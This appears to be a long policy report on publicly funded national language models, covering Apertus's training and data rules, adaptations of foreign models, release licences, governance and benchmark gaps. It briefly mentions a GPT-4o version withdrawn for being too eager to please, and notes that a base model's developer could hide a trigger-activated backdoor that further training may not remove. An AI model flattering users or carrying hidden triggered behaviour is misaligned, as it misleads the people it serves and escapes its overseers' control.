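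Licences matter more in fine-tuning. The Swiss team excluded datasets whose licences forbid commercial use or require users to share their own work on the same terms. To measure the effect, it fine-tuned a partly trained 8-billion-weight model on a widely used American collection, with and without the excluded parts. Removing those parts lowered the model's score on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, from 53.8 to 39.1 percent. On a multilingual version of the same exam, the score fell only from 52.9 to 50.0, and on school mathematics it rose from 47.9 to 50.1. The small fall on the multilingual version suggests that the model lost little knowledge. Much of the fall on MMLU probably comes from how the model sets out its reasoning and answers, which developers can fix with other data.

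The rules also keep out most modern books and paywalled newspapers. In 2024, Norway's government asked the National Library and several research partners to test the value of such material by training Norwegian models with and without copyrighted works. Newspapers and non-fiction improved the results on Norwegian tests, while fiction did not help and may have made them somewhat worse. A country with a small language has less free text to use instead, so such a rule harms its models more than it would harm an English-speaking country's.

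### Five stages and a learning rate that was too low

The team trained the 70-billion-parameter model in five stages, with better text in later stages. The first 5 trillion tokens were broad web text with some code and mathematics. For the next 4 trillion, the team selected English text more strictly, and then it added more mathematics. After 12 trillion tokens, it used only the best-scoring tenth of pages in the large languages.

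During the last 1.5 trillion tokens, the team lowered the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, to a tenth of its peak. It also added Wikipedia, translations and examples of tasks with answers at this stage. Good text is scarce, and developers have found it especially useful at the end of training, when the steps get smaller.

The team chose the text for each stage by running trials on a model with 1.5 billion weights. It replaced 30 percent of the usual mixture with a candidate dataset, trained for 100 billion tokens and compared test scores. The learning rate stayed constant until the final stage, which let the team extend the run from the planned 9 trillion tokens to 15 trillion.

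The team then trained the models to handle longer documents. It raised the maximum length from 4,096 tokens, about 3,000 words, to 65,536 in four steps, partly by training on scanned library books. Finally, it fine-tuned the models on about 4 million examples of instructions and answers, and trained them further to favour better answers.

Training was stable apart from hardware and software faults at the computing centre. The team tried to speed up the smaller model's training by switching to FP8, a format that stores numbers in 8 bits. Training became 26 percent faster, but after about 300 billion tokens the model's errors rose sharply, so the team went back to an earlier copy of the model and the slower format.

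The 70-billion-weight model's learning rate was probably a more lasting mistake. Models usually improve noticeably when developers lower the rate at the end of training, but this one hardly did. Hernández-Cano and colleagues suspect that the rate had been too low, and say that their schedule left no time for large-scale trials. Before fine-tuning, the large model scored only 61.8 percent on MMLU, against 59.3 for a model with about a ninth of the weights. The team returned to the large model a year later and found that twice the original rate worked better.

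### Apertus 1.5

The version the Swiss released on 24 July 2026 is the same pair of models after further pretraining, on 4 trillion tokens for the smaller and 2 trillion for the larger. Both can now process images and speech but still answer only in text, and both accept up to 262,144 tokens at once.

The developers added images and speech by converting them into tokens. *Apertus 1.5* explains that a program replaces each block of 16 by 16 pixels with one of 131,072 codes, so a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes 1,024 tokens. A minute of speech becomes 2,400 tokens. The model first trained on images and recordings without text, learning to predict their tokens. It then trained on captioned images and transcribed speech, learning to predict only the words. Switzerland's public model takes its image converter from Emu3.5, which was developed by BAAI, a state-linked Chinese institute.

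The opt-out rules work less well for images. Many image datasets record where the picture file was stored but not the page on which it appeared, so the developers could not tell whose robots.txt to check. For one large dataset that did record the pages, they considered keeping only websites whose robots.txt they had already checked, but that would have removed 96 percent of the dataset. Instead, they removed only sites known to have opted out, which reduced the dataset by 2 percent.

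In the new thinking mode, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. To prepare the fine-tuning data, the developers had a trial version attempt each mathematics problem eight times. They added worked reasoning only to problems it failed every time, and kept the rest without it. They used worked reasoning sparingly because, in trials, training on it raised mathematics scores by 7 to 18 points but lowered scores for following instructions by 12 to 14. The drop occurred mostly because about a quarter of the reasoning got stuck in repetition. Much of the reasoning in Apertus's fine-tuning data came from larger open-weight models, including China's Kimi and Qwen and Google's Gemma.

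The first attempt at training the smaller model failed, and the developers started again. They had doubled the learning rate because that had worked better in small trials, and they had accidentally left out the best English pages, mathematics and code. The files were scattered across staff members' personal folders, and nobody had a complete list. Later, the supercomputer's automatic clean-up deleted part of the data, which the developers had to regenerate. They halved the larger model's planned training to free chips for the next Apertus, which is one reason the larger model is hardly better with images than the smaller one.

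The new training still improved both models considerably. These are scores in percent before fine-tuning, with a small Chinese open-weight model for comparison:

| Test | Apertus 1.0, 8B | Apertus 1.5, 8B | Apertus 1.0, 70B | Apertus 1.5, 70B | Qwen3.5, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (hard exam questions) | 29.6 | 38.5 | 36.0 | 43.8 | 58.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 47.2 | 66.2 | 54.0 | 70.7 | 87.0 |
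| HumanEval (programming) | 48.6 | 81.8 | 55.9 | 84.6 | 93.5 |
| XCOPA (everyday reasoning, 11 languages) | 65.6 | 64.9 | 69.9 | 68.0 | 64.1 |

Alibaba's model has about an eighth as many weights as the larger Apertus model, yet easily beats it on everything except everyday reasoning in many languages. The data rules are unlikely to explain a gap this large, since most of them reduced performance only slightly in the trials. In the announcement by CSCS (2026), the Swiss computing centre, Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says that Apertus is not meant to compete with private companies' frontier models.

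Apertus does offer support for Romansh, a language that other developers have neglected. Romansh is Switzerland's fourth national language, with about 60,000 speakers and six main written varieties. The team assembled some 46,000 Romansh fine-tuning examples, including dictionary entries and translations. Bilingual speakers then rated translations from German into the Sursilvan variety without knowing which model had produced them. The smaller Apertus 1.5 model scored 77 out of 100, a European model with 22 billion weights scored 3.5, and one from the French company Mistral scored zero. The raters were the authors and people they knew, but it is hard to attribute so large a difference to bias. Translations into Swiss German dialects remained poor, scoring around 30.

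### Text that private labs may lack

A state can train a model on text it already holds and ask others for more. Apertus 1.5's developers added Swiss court decisions to its training data. The Asia Business Daily's *"Collecting Training Data for Domestic AI"... Government Seeks Public-Private Data Providers* reports that South Korea's science ministry invited public and private bodies to offer data, either free or for a price, between 23 June and 21 July 2025. The ministry planned to choose the competing teams first and then settle what data each would use. The provider, the team and two government data agencies would then sign an agreement on price, permitted use and liability.

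In return, the ministry offered to help pay for cleaning the data and to reimburse the cost of some copyrighted material. It was also considering giving providers early access to AI services and extra points when they applied to other government schemes. A private lab can't easily match this, because a ministry can offer favourable treatment as well as money. The prospect of such treatment also puts some pressure on firms that depend on government contracts.

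National libraries may be the best source of training text. In many countries publishers must by law give the library a copy of everything they print, so it holds books and newspapers that web crawlers have not collected. But owning a copy does not give a library the right to train a model on it. Norway's experiment was partly meant to help decide whether to pay authors and publishers. In the Netherlands, the developers of the publicly funded model GPT-NL agreed with the country's news publishers in 2025 that the publishers would supply their archives and share in the model's revenue.

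Such agreements conflict with full openness. A publisher may let a developer train on its archive but will rarely let the developer post the archive online. A country that wants its newspapers in the model probably can't publish all the training data, but it could let auditors inspect the data in private.

### Adapting a foreign model

Singapore's national programme, AI Singapore, has both trained models from scratch and built on foreign ones. In December 2023, it released SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages such as Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese. It trained the first versions from scratch, using nearly a trillion tokens for the larger one, which had 7 billion weights. In 2024 it switched to continued pretraining of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, and in November 2025 it released a 32-billion-weight version based on Alibaba's Qwen3.

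At six operations per weight per token, training the original 7-billion-weight model took about 4 × 10²² operations. AI Singapore trained the Qwen version on a little over 100 billion further tokens, which took about 2 × 10²² operations. It therefore used about half the computing to get a model more than four times as large, which Alibaba had already trained on trillions of tokens.

The change of supplier also shows that a programme built on a foreign model can be less dependent on it than it seems. AI Singapore had to repeat its training for each new base, but it could reuse its collection of Southeast Asian text and its own tests. It also kept a Gemma version alongside the Qwen one. A country can switch like this only while several companies give away good models.

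The most detailed account of the costs comes from an information company, Thomson Reuters. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company worked with Imperial College London to adapt a Qwen model with 397 billion weights for law, tax and journalism. No more than three dozen engineers and scientists worked on it, and they finished three months after their first experiments with that model. The final run took three weeks and cost less than $450,000 in chip time. But total development cost about $40 million, most of it for research and tools the company can use again. A government would have to pay for similar research and tools the first time.

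Thomson's average score across 24 tests was 78.5, compared with 73.0 for the original Qwen and 79.5 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. More than half of the tests were in law, tax or journalism, so the average favours a model built for those fields. A single test of political neutrality, on which the score rose from 51.5 to 97.3, accounts for over a third of the improvement over Qwen. The gains in legal work were still large, such as a rise from 70.6 to 85.7 on a test of long legal assignments.

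Chen and colleagues say they almost eliminated forgetting, the tendency of a model to lose old skills while learning new ones. But their own results show that Thomson's scores fell from 43.9 to 39.9 in programming and from 66.7 to 60.3 on a safety test of robustness. A law firm can tolerate these losses, but they matter more for a public model, which also has to serve programmers.

The neutrality result can support either side of the argument. It shows that developers can correct an inherited slant cheaply once they know about it, but also how slanted a popular base model can be before correction. A test finds only the slants it checks for, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they have no control over the data behind the original Qwen. A base model's developer could also have hidden a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger, and further training may not remove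 it.

### What counts as built from scratch

South Korea did not define its from-scratch rule precisely until a dispute forced it to. In early January 2026, the head of the startup Sionic AI accused Upstage of deriving its 100-billion-weight model from one by China's Zhipu. The evidence was that the two models' normalisation weights, which rescale the numbers passing between layers, looked almost identical. But these weights usually all start at 1 and tend to stay positive and fairly similar, so unrelated models can look alike by this measure. Upstage presented its training records at a public meeting, and its accuser apologised.

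The next accusation was correct and led to Naver Cloud's disqualification on 15 January. The company's model used weights from Alibaba's Qwen in its image encoder, the component that turns pictures into numbers a language model can process. Naver said it had trained the language model itself and that using a proven image component was a sensible engineering choice. The ministry decided teams could copy a published design but had to start from blank weights and do the training themselves. SK Telecom, whose code resembled DeepSeek's, therefore stayed in.

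Apertus 1.5 would probably have failed this test, because its developers used BAAI's pretrained image converter and adapted the text-token vocabulary of a Mistral model. Yet they have published more about how they made their model than any of the Korean teams has, and few people would call it a Chinese or French product.

The Korean rule makes sense if the aim is to learn how to train every part of a model, since a team that downloads an encoder has not shown that it can make one. It is too strict as a protection against foreign suppliers, because Naver had the encoder's weights on its own machines, where Alibaba could not switch them off, and could have trained a replacement later. The undisclosed training data is a stronger reason to object to the encoder, but a ministry worried about that would also have to ask where its teams get their fine-tuning examples, which foreign models often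 generate.

### When training from scratch is worth the money

A government that mainly wants a capable assistant for its ministries and schools is clearly better off adapting a foreign model. The table of scores shows how far a competent public team can fall behind, and the gap is unlikely to close while companies spend far more on each new model.

Training from scratch still makes sense for a country that needs to inspect the training data or wants engineers with experience of a full training run. The Swiss team found in 2025 that its learning rate had been too low, and in 2026 that it needed a complete list of its files. Those lessons should improve the next model, Apertus 2, which Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) says to expect within months.

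A country can also adapt another country's fully open model. It then knows what the original developers used, and can start again from the same data if they stop. Within Switzerland, EPFL researchers have used Apertus as one of the bases for a family of fully open medical models. The drawback is a weaker starting point. If AI Singapore moved from Qwen to Apertus, it could inspect all the training data, but it would have to make up a large deficit in mathematics and general knowledge before its users noticed any benefit.

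## Release, access and control of the shared model

Other countries can build on Apertus because its developers published everything that went into it. Few public programmes release as much, and a programme that releases more has less control afterwards.

### Five ways to release a model

In this table, the issuer is whoever releases the model:

| Type of release | What the issuer can refuse | What the issuer can observe | What the issuer can withdraw |
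|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service only | Any user and any request | Every prompt and answer, if it keeps records | The whole model, at any time |
| Weights on application | Applicants it does not approve | Who has a copy, and what they said it was for | Permission to use the copy, but not the copy |
| Weights under a use-restricting licence | Banned uses, if it finds out about them | Little beyond the number of downloads | The licence of a user who breaks the rules |
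| Weights under a free licence | Almost nothing | Little beyond the number of downloads | Only future versions |
| Full release | Almost nothing | Little beyond the number of downloads, plus faults that outsiders report | Only future versions, which others can also make |

BAAI used two of these methods at once. Anyone who accepted a user agreement could use its hosted Wu Dao platform, but people who wanted to download GLM-130B had to apply and describe their background and intended use. Ding and Xiao, who applied for both, found that the agreements banned harmful content and disclaimed responsibility for the models' output. BAAI had good reason to check GLM-130B's users more strictly, because it could close a Wu Dao account but could not take back a downloaded copy of GLM-130B.

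GLM-130B's licence allowed only non-commercial research, so the kind of small firm Yuan and colleagues had in mind could not build a product on the weights. The licence also banned any use that might undermine China's national security or unity, and required disputes to go to a court in Haidian.

BigScience, the international collaboration to which France donated computing time, released BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, in July 2022. Users did not have to apply for access, but the model's Responsible AI License bans certain uses. Users may not interpret medical results with BLOOM, use it to predict whether someone will commit a crime, or publish text it generates without saying that a machine wrote it. Anyone who passes on the model, modified or not, must impose the same bans.

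The bans in BLOOM's licence are hard to enforce. BigScience was a temporary collaboration, so it is unclear who would look for violations or go to court over them. The licence reserves a right to restrict misuse remotely, but nothing in the downloaded file lets the issuer do so. The bans also rule out some good uses, such as a careful hospital using BLOOM to help explain scan results. Fraudsters will ignore the licence, so in practice such a licence mostly restrains organisations that have lawyers. That may still be useful, since these organisations include police forces and immigration offices.

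AI Singapore released its first SEA-LION models under the MIT licence, which requires users to do little more than keep the copyright notice. When it began building on Llama and Gemma, it also had to accept Meta's and Google's terms, because those terms cover modified versions. A programme that adapts a foreign model may therefore not be free to choose its own licence.

The Swiss team released Apertus under Apache 2.0, another free licence, which allows commercial use and which the issuer cannot revoke from someone who follows it. If a person asks the developers to remove their personal data from the model, the developers can't change the copies that others have downloaded. The terms on the original download page therefore advised users to fetch a new file of deletion requests every six months and use it to filter the data out of the model's output. A Swiss canton will probably do this, but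 nobody can tell whether a company abroad does.

OpenEuroLLM has come close to full release, which lets users check and repeat the developers' work. WATTBA's *Europees open AI-model Prelude laat iedereen zien hoe het is gemaakt* (2026) reports that the consortium released Prelude 9B with its weights, training code, logs and much of its training data.

### The Dutch controlled licence

GPT-NL, the publicly funded Dutch model, does not fit neatly into the table. Its developers' policy is to publish the code and the training data they are free to share, and to describe the rest, but they give out the weights only on request.

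Three public organisations are developing the model with €13.5 million from the state: the research organisation TNO, the Netherlands Forensic Institute, and SURF, which provides computing to Dutch universities. TNO's *GPT-NL* explains that a "controlled licence" lets the developers know who is using the model, so they can tell those users about changes, for example after a publisher withdraws its texts.

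GPT-NL is to be free for non-commercial researchers, but companies will have to pay for it. The conditions of its subsidy require prices that cover the running costs, according to Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live* (2026). Apertus is free to download, so GPT-NL needs to offer Dutch companies something better.

The decision to serve companies also changed which copyright rule applies to the training data. In the EU, research institutions may analyse texts for scientific research even if the copyright owners object, but owners can opt out of analysis for other purposes. UKB (2025), the consortium of Dutch university libraries, concluded that the opt-out rule applies to GPT-NL because companies will use it too.

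GPT-NL's developers decided to use copyrighted text only with permission, which is stricter than the law requires, so they could not use the universities' collections of student theses. Students own the copyright to their theses, and UKB's copyright group knew of no university that had ever told students they could opt out. The group considered it unethical, and a breach of the universities' duty of care, to approve the use of existing theses retroactively. It suggested asking future students for permission when they upload their work. The national library supplied only public-domain material.

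Dutch news publishers agreed to take part in GPT-NL. According to Open Future's *GPT-NL respects copyright* (2026), they receive nothing upfront, and the contributors share half of the net licence revenue. It is unclear how much of this will reach the journalists who wrote the articles.

The developers originally wanted to let publishers leave at any time, but found they could not retrain the model for every departure. TNO's *De ontwikkeling van GPT-NL* (2026) describes two alternatives. The developers can take measures to stop a departing publisher's content from appearing in the model's answers, or they can keep paying the publisher until they launch a version trained without it. The same rules apply to every contributor, and TNO publishes them. This is a fair solution to a problem any developer with licensed data will have, although a publisher that objects on principle gets only payment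 or filtering until the next version.

The larger risk for the publishers is that few people will buy the model. Open Future compared published scores on four Dutch tests and found that the 8-billion-weight Apertus model beat GPT-NL on all of them, although GPT-NL is larger and made for Dutch. On factual knowledge, GPT-NL scored barely better than guessing. GPT-NL's scores date from before fine-tuning, and the two models differ in more than their data policies, so the comparison doesn't show how much the need for permission lowered GPT-NL's scores. But at this level of performance, half of the model's revenue is unlikely to support many newsrooms.

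Outsiders have also had trouble judging the model. Five trials began in February 2026, three financed by the Dutch interior ministry and the other two by TNO and the forensic institute. One tests GPT-NL in a chatbot that almost 30 municipalities use, and another in a tool that helps civil servants write clearer letters. In June, Open Future pointed out that nobody with access had described the model's performance on the record. TNO planned a wider release for the second half of the year, and in November it reported on a newsroom trial at the publisher DPG Media. A controlled licence can help the issuer keep its promises to publishers, but taxpayers also need some way to judge the model they have paid for, which early access for a few independent researchers would have provided.

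### Who runs the model, and who pays

Anyone who downloads a model still needs chips to run it. The larger Apertus model's weights are about 140 gigabytes. A typical data-centre GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two can hold the weights, with 20 gigabytes left for the text users are working on. To serve many people at once, an operator would probably want four. At an assumed price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, running four GPUs all year costs about $88,000, excluding staff. The cost is the same whether they serve one person or several hundred, so most small organisations should share them.

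Some organisations run Apertus themselves to keep their documents on their own systems. The canton of Ticino is introducing an in-house translation tool based on it. The first users will be employees whose confidential data must stay within the canton's own data centre, according to Rudi Belotti in *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* (Russo). Bajour, a small news outlet in Basel, also runs the model locally, to prepare political news and search years of parliamentary transcripts. For users with less hardware, the Swiss team has released Apertus Mini, a set of 16 compact models.

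Academics can query language models through a service at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), which launched it for its own users and, through them, the country's universities. The centre pays for the machines with public money and tracks how much computing each user uses. According to CSCS's *LLM Inference API Service*, the centre installs and repairs the software and offers only a few models, to keep the chips busy and the cost down. It does not record prompts or answers, which protects unpublished research but prevents the centre from studying the prompts to find out where the model fails.

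Companies can buy access to Apertus from Swisscom, Switzerland's largest telecommunications company, which runs the model on its own Swiss platform. Because customers pay for this service, it should survive a cut in research funding if enough firms want it. The Swiss state owns a majority of Swisscom, which also contributes to the programme that develops the model.

Everyone else can use Apertus through its official international host, the Public AI Inference Utility. Visitors can talk to the smaller version without logging in. Public AI's *About us* describes the utility as a non-profit project and lists Mozilla, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Cultural Innovation as its funders. National and industry partners donate the computing clusters, and software sends each request to an available cluster. Public AI has listed Australia's national computing centre and Germany's Jülich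 supercomputing centre among its partners, so public institutions in other countries help to run a model that the Swiss public paid to train.

This last service has the weakest finances. Donated GPU time and advertising support the free access, and Hugging Face, the website from which most people download open models, reports that state and institutional contributions are meant to provide long-term stability. A computing centre that lends its chips can ask for them back when its own scientists need them. Yet this is the service that schools, clubs and small firms would use. Public AI's *Become a Model Partner* also describes the work a host takes over from a model's developers, including the user interface, backups when a cluster fails, data storage and compliance with privacy law. A government that wants the general public to use its model should budget for several years of this work from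 the start.

Commercial companies may host an open model without any subsidy if it is good enough. Since 1 December 2026 the German company Hetzner has run four open models in its European data centres. One is GLM 5.3, which it offers more cheaply than the model's Chinese maker, Zhipu, according to WATTBA's *Hetzner verhuurt open AI-modellen vanuit Europa, goedkoper dan de maker zelf* (2026). Four years earlier, access to the GLM series required an application form.

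The choice of host can also reduce the independence that a country wanted from its model. *Open en Europese taalmodellen bij de overheid* (Van der Weide, van Baalen and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Dutch government, mentions that customers can use models from the French company Mistral through Microsoft's cloud. An American company can then cut off the service, even though the model is European.

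### Who decides

People can use a model with freely available weights as they like, but this doesn't let them help decide how the developers make the next one. A few researchers make most of those decisions in Switzerland, while South Korea's science ministry shares them with the companies in its contest.

| Decision | Apertus | South Korea's contest |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developers, with regard to Swiss law and the EU's AI Act | Each company, under the ministry's from-scratch rule and data agreements |
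| The model's values | The developers, in the Apertus Charter | Each company |
| Release date | The developers | Each company, in time for the ministry's evaluations |
| Length of support | No fixed term; depends on continued computing time and funding | For public support, the ministry and parliament; after that, each company |

CSCS names three leaders for Apertus: Martin Jaggi and Antoine Bosselut of EPFL, and Imanol Schlag of ETH Zurich. Jaggi is also on the steering committee of the Swiss AI Initiative, and Bosselut is one of the initiative's leaders, so some of the people who make the model also help supervise it. The main outside influence comes from CSCS and the ETH Board, either of which could slow the project by reducing its support. CSCS contributed more than 10 million GPU-hours to Apertus and related research, and the ETH Board, which oversees both universities, provides further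 funding.

Outsiders who object to Apertus have no vote, but they do have several options. Website owners can block AI crawlers and expect the next version to respect that. Researchers can search the training data and publish the problems they find, and users can change the weights. Outsiders in Korea can inspect less, although there are more officials they can complain to. Sionic AI's accusation led Upstage to show its training records in public, Motif obtained the contest's scores by asking for them, and members of parliament have questioned the minister. These routes work best for rival companies and politicians. A teacher who thinks one of the Korean models gives pupils bad answers would have to persuade the company that made it.

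Garrido-Merchán suggests judging such arrangements by principles that the economist Elinor Ostrom drew from long-lived shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. In the systems that lasted, the people affected by the rules could usually take part in changing them. The people who checked compliance answered to the members, and members could settle disputes quickly and cheaply. Apertus does well on checking, because anybody can do it, but poorly on changing the rules, because its users can only make suggestions.

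GPT-NL gives outsiders a more formal role. Data contributors can join its Content Board, and the Dutch national library has been a member since 2024. CENL's *KB becomes launching partner of GPT-NL* reports that the library gets a say in the model's development and future in return for its texts. But the board represents data contributors, whose interests may differ from users'. For example, a publisher might want a filter that stops the model from quoting old newspapers, while a history teacher would want the quotations.

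### The Apertus Charter and China's content rules

The Apertus Charter, formerly the Swiss AI Charter, is a published list of principles for how the model should answer. It covers accuracy, respect, preventing harm and what to do when values conflict, and draws on Swiss political traditions such as neutrality and consensus. Hernández-Cano and colleagues used it in fine-tuning. On controversial questions, another language model graded possible answers against the charter, and the training favoured the higher-graded ones. A small survey of Swiss residents found broad agreement with the principles. This is some evidence of public support, but people readily agree with general statements about respect and accuracy, and might still disagree about how the model should answer a question on immigration.

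The charter applies only to the model the Swiss team releases. Anyone with the weights can train it to follow different principles. Thomson Reuters and Imperial College London did this with Alibaba's Qwen before they made the Thomson model, retraining it to fit their own values and naming the result Snowdon. Chen and colleagues present control over a model's values as one of the main reasons for an institution to adapt open weights.

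Public AI, which hosts Apertus for the general public, promises in *About the Inference Utility* to be open about its funding, its operating principles and how it selects models. This lets users see why the utility offers a particular model, but does not give them the power to change the selection.

China's principles are compulsory and apply to the service instead of the weights. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to anyone who offers such a service to the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and must not generate content that incites people to overthrow the state or undermine national unity. The rules also ban discrimination and require respect for privacy and intellectual property, provisions that would fit easily into the Swiss charter. Providers whose services could influence public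 opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities.

A technical standard from 2024 turned these rules into tests. A provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers to a sample of them must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse. It also must not refuse more than 5 percent of a separate set of questions about subjects such as Chinese history, politics and culture, so that developers can't pass with a model that avoids every sensitive subject.

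Under the same standard, companies building on someone else's model were to use one already registered. Regulators could therefore influence the base model as well as the finished product. Research and internal use are exempt, so an institute such as BAAI can study a model without registering it, but a company that turns the model into a public chatbot has to comply.

In China, providers must run a complaints service and respond to complaints, and users can also report providers to the authorities. This is a clearer procedure than Apertus users have for harmful answers. But it exists to enforce the state's rules, and users who think the state bans too much can't use it to change those rules. A Swiss user who dislikes the charter can criticise it openly or remove its influence from a private copy of the model.

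These rules do not apply to a company that hosts a Chinese model's weights in Germany for German customers. The company can leave out the filters that a Chinese service would have, though any political slant the model learned in training remains.

### Changing a model that people already use

A private lab that offers only a hosted service can change or withdraw its model without asking anyone. Open Future describes how the abrupt removal of access to Anthropic's Fable model in June 2026 started a debate in the Netherlands about dependence on American companies. A Dutch firm that had built a product on the model had no copy to keep using.

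The same power lets a lab correct a mistake for everyone at once. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that was too eager to please, and ChatGPT users got the earlier version back without having to do anything.

The Apertus developers could not do this. They could publish a corrected model, and CSCS, Swisscom and Public AI could install it on their services. Ticino and Bajour would have to replace their own copies, and users unknown to the developers might keep the faulty version for years. GPT-NL's controlled licence would help here because TNO could write to every licensee, but TNO could not make them all switch. TNO says it can't retrain the model whenever a publisher leaves, partly because it is difficult to get every customer onto the latest version.

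Sudden corrections can also cause trouble. A hospital that has spent months testing one version of a model will not want it replaced overnight, even by one that is better on average. A public programme can serve both kinds of user by correcting its hosted service quickly and letting organisations keep numbered versions of the weights. Apertus already works much like this. CSCS promises regular updates over the coming years, but does not say until what date the developers will fix faults in version 1.5. A hospital or canton would need that date before relying on one version for long.

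## Public and private models compared

A hospital that keeps one version of Apertus for several years avoids repeated testing, but the models it could have bought from a private lab improve in the meantime. Whether that matters depends on how far behind the public model was at the start and what the hospital uses it for. Public programmes trail private labs in computing power, test scores and number of users, by very different margins.

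### Chips and money

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that the share of the world's AI computing power owned by governments and universities fell from about 60 percent in 2019 to about 15 percent in 2025, while companies' share rose from under 40 percent to about 80 percent. The rest belongs to mixed projects, such as company machines for which a government paid more than a quarter of the cost. The actual shift may be larger, because companies publish less about their machines than public owners do.

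Public computing power grew throughout this period, but more slowly than private computing power. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, puts the growth at 1.8 times a year for the public sector and 2.7 times for the private sector. At those rates, the ratio of private to public computing power rises by half every year. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

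A government that owns few chips can still carry out a large training run by renting them from such companies, as India does, but it needs enough money. The American government awarded about $20.4 billion in AI contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024, while private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025 alone (Stanford HAI, *AI Index Report 2026*). European governments committed about $3.7 billion from 2013 to 2024. These public totals cover all kinds of AI, and only part of the money went to base models.

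Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) allows a comparison between South Korea's frontier programme and OpenAI. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and its president testified that it would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. The Korean programme's budget of about $3.5 billion is very large for a public project, but it would cover less than four weeks of OpenAI's expected 2026 spending. The comparison is a little unfair to Korea, which is buying chips it can use for years, while OpenAI mostly rents and needs many of its chips to serve customers.

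The gap with Switzerland is larger. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. At the same efficiency, those chips could have supplied the 6 million GPU-hours used in the original Apertus training run in about three and a half hours.

### Scores on the same tests

Developers choose which tests to report, and the results are usually flattering. In *K-EXAONE-2.0-750B-A37B*, LG AI Research describes its latest contest model as broadly competitive with leading open-weight models. India's Sarvam AI says its larger model performs close to frontier models. An outside evaluator that gives every model the same tests is a safer source.

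Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking company, compares AI models using its Intelligence Index, which South Korea's ministry used in its contest. According to the company's *Kimi K3 vs K-EXAONE*, the version in use in August 2026 combined nine tests. GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam contain expert-level questions, CritPt contains physics problems, and SciCode tests scientific programming. AA-LCR tests reasoning over long documents, and AA-Omniscience tests factual knowledge and deducts points for wrong answers. The other three test complete tasks: office work in GDPval, customer service for a bank in τ³-Banking, and computer work using typed commands in Terminal-Bench.

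Money Today's *A "Dokpa-mo" Effect?* (2026) lists the Korean scores. The table sets them beside those of other models on the same version of the index:

| Model | Developer | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading Anthropic model | American private lab | Closed | 63 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot, China | Open | 60 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek, China | Open | 52 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | Alibaba, China | Open | 52 |
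| Motif 3 | Motif, eliminated from Korea's contest | Open | 47 |
| Solar Pro 4 | Upstage, still in the contest | Closed | 42 |
| A.X K2 | SK Telecom, still in the contest | Open | 35 |
| K-EXAONE 2.0 | LG AI Research, still in the contest | Open | 31 |
| o3 (April 2025) | OpenAI | Closed | 31 (estimate) |

Korea's contest began with a target of 95 percent of the performance of leading models. By this crude measure, the best remaining team had reached two thirds of the top score and the other two about half, while Kimi K3, which anyone can download, had reached 95 percent.

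Size does not explain the gap. A.X K2 has 692 billion weights and K-EXAONE 2.0 has 750 billion, but both scored far below a Qwen model with 27 billion, which the software developer Willison (2026) called "truly astonishing". A model that small fits on a single data-centre GPU.

The gap can also be measured in time. LG's August 2026 model scored about the same as OpenAI's o3, released sixteen months earlier. Upstage's model was closer, scoring one point below MiMo-V2.5-Pro, a model from the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi that Artificial Analysis (2026) had tested by the end of April. For comparison, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculated in June that the best open-weight model matched a private one only 3.4 months older.

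Artificial Analysis nonetheless called South Korea a clear third in AI, behind the United States and China. It credited local talent, public investment and the contest's incentives (Kim 2026, *AAII*). The ranking is fair, since few other countries have four developers at this level, but it reflects how many competent companies Korea has more than how close they are to the leaders.

Scores from different versions of the index are not comparable, because Artificial Analysis keeps making it harder. LG's first K-EXAONE scored 32 in January 2026, which made it seventh in the world among open-weight models, according to The Korea Times (2026). The same model scored 22 on the August version.

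### Harder tests, wider gaps

Version 5 of the index, which followed in the autumn, concentrates on long professional tasks. In some tests, models run workflows across several business programs or change the code of real software projects. In another, GDP.pdf, they answer questions about 100 professional documents totalling 4,592 pages, and an answer counts only if it meets every criterion set by experts.

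On this version, Upstage scores 14 points (Artificial Analysis' *Solar Pro 4*) and SK Telecom 9 (Artificial Analysis' *A.X-K2*), while Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47 (Artificial Analysis' *开放权重模型比较*). Upstage's score was 70 percent of Moonshot's in August and is 30 percent now. Some of that drop reflects Moonshot's progress between the two versions, but the individual tests suggest that the type of task matters more. Upstage's model correctly answers 89 percent of the graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond, but it completes none of the jobs in the newer Terminal-Bench and passes 7 percent of GDP.pdf (Opper's *Solar Pro 4*). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 33.2 percent of GDP.pdf in September (Artificial Analysis (2026)). Upstage's model also takes 65 minutes for an average task on the index, while comparable models take about seven.

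Small differences in reliability between public and private models matter more in long jobs than in exam questions, because a long job requires dozens of correct steps in a row. A model that is slightly less reliable at each step may almost never finish. A government would therefore notice the difference immediately in software that handles planning applications from beginning to end, but hardly at all in a chatbot that answers questions about parking permits.

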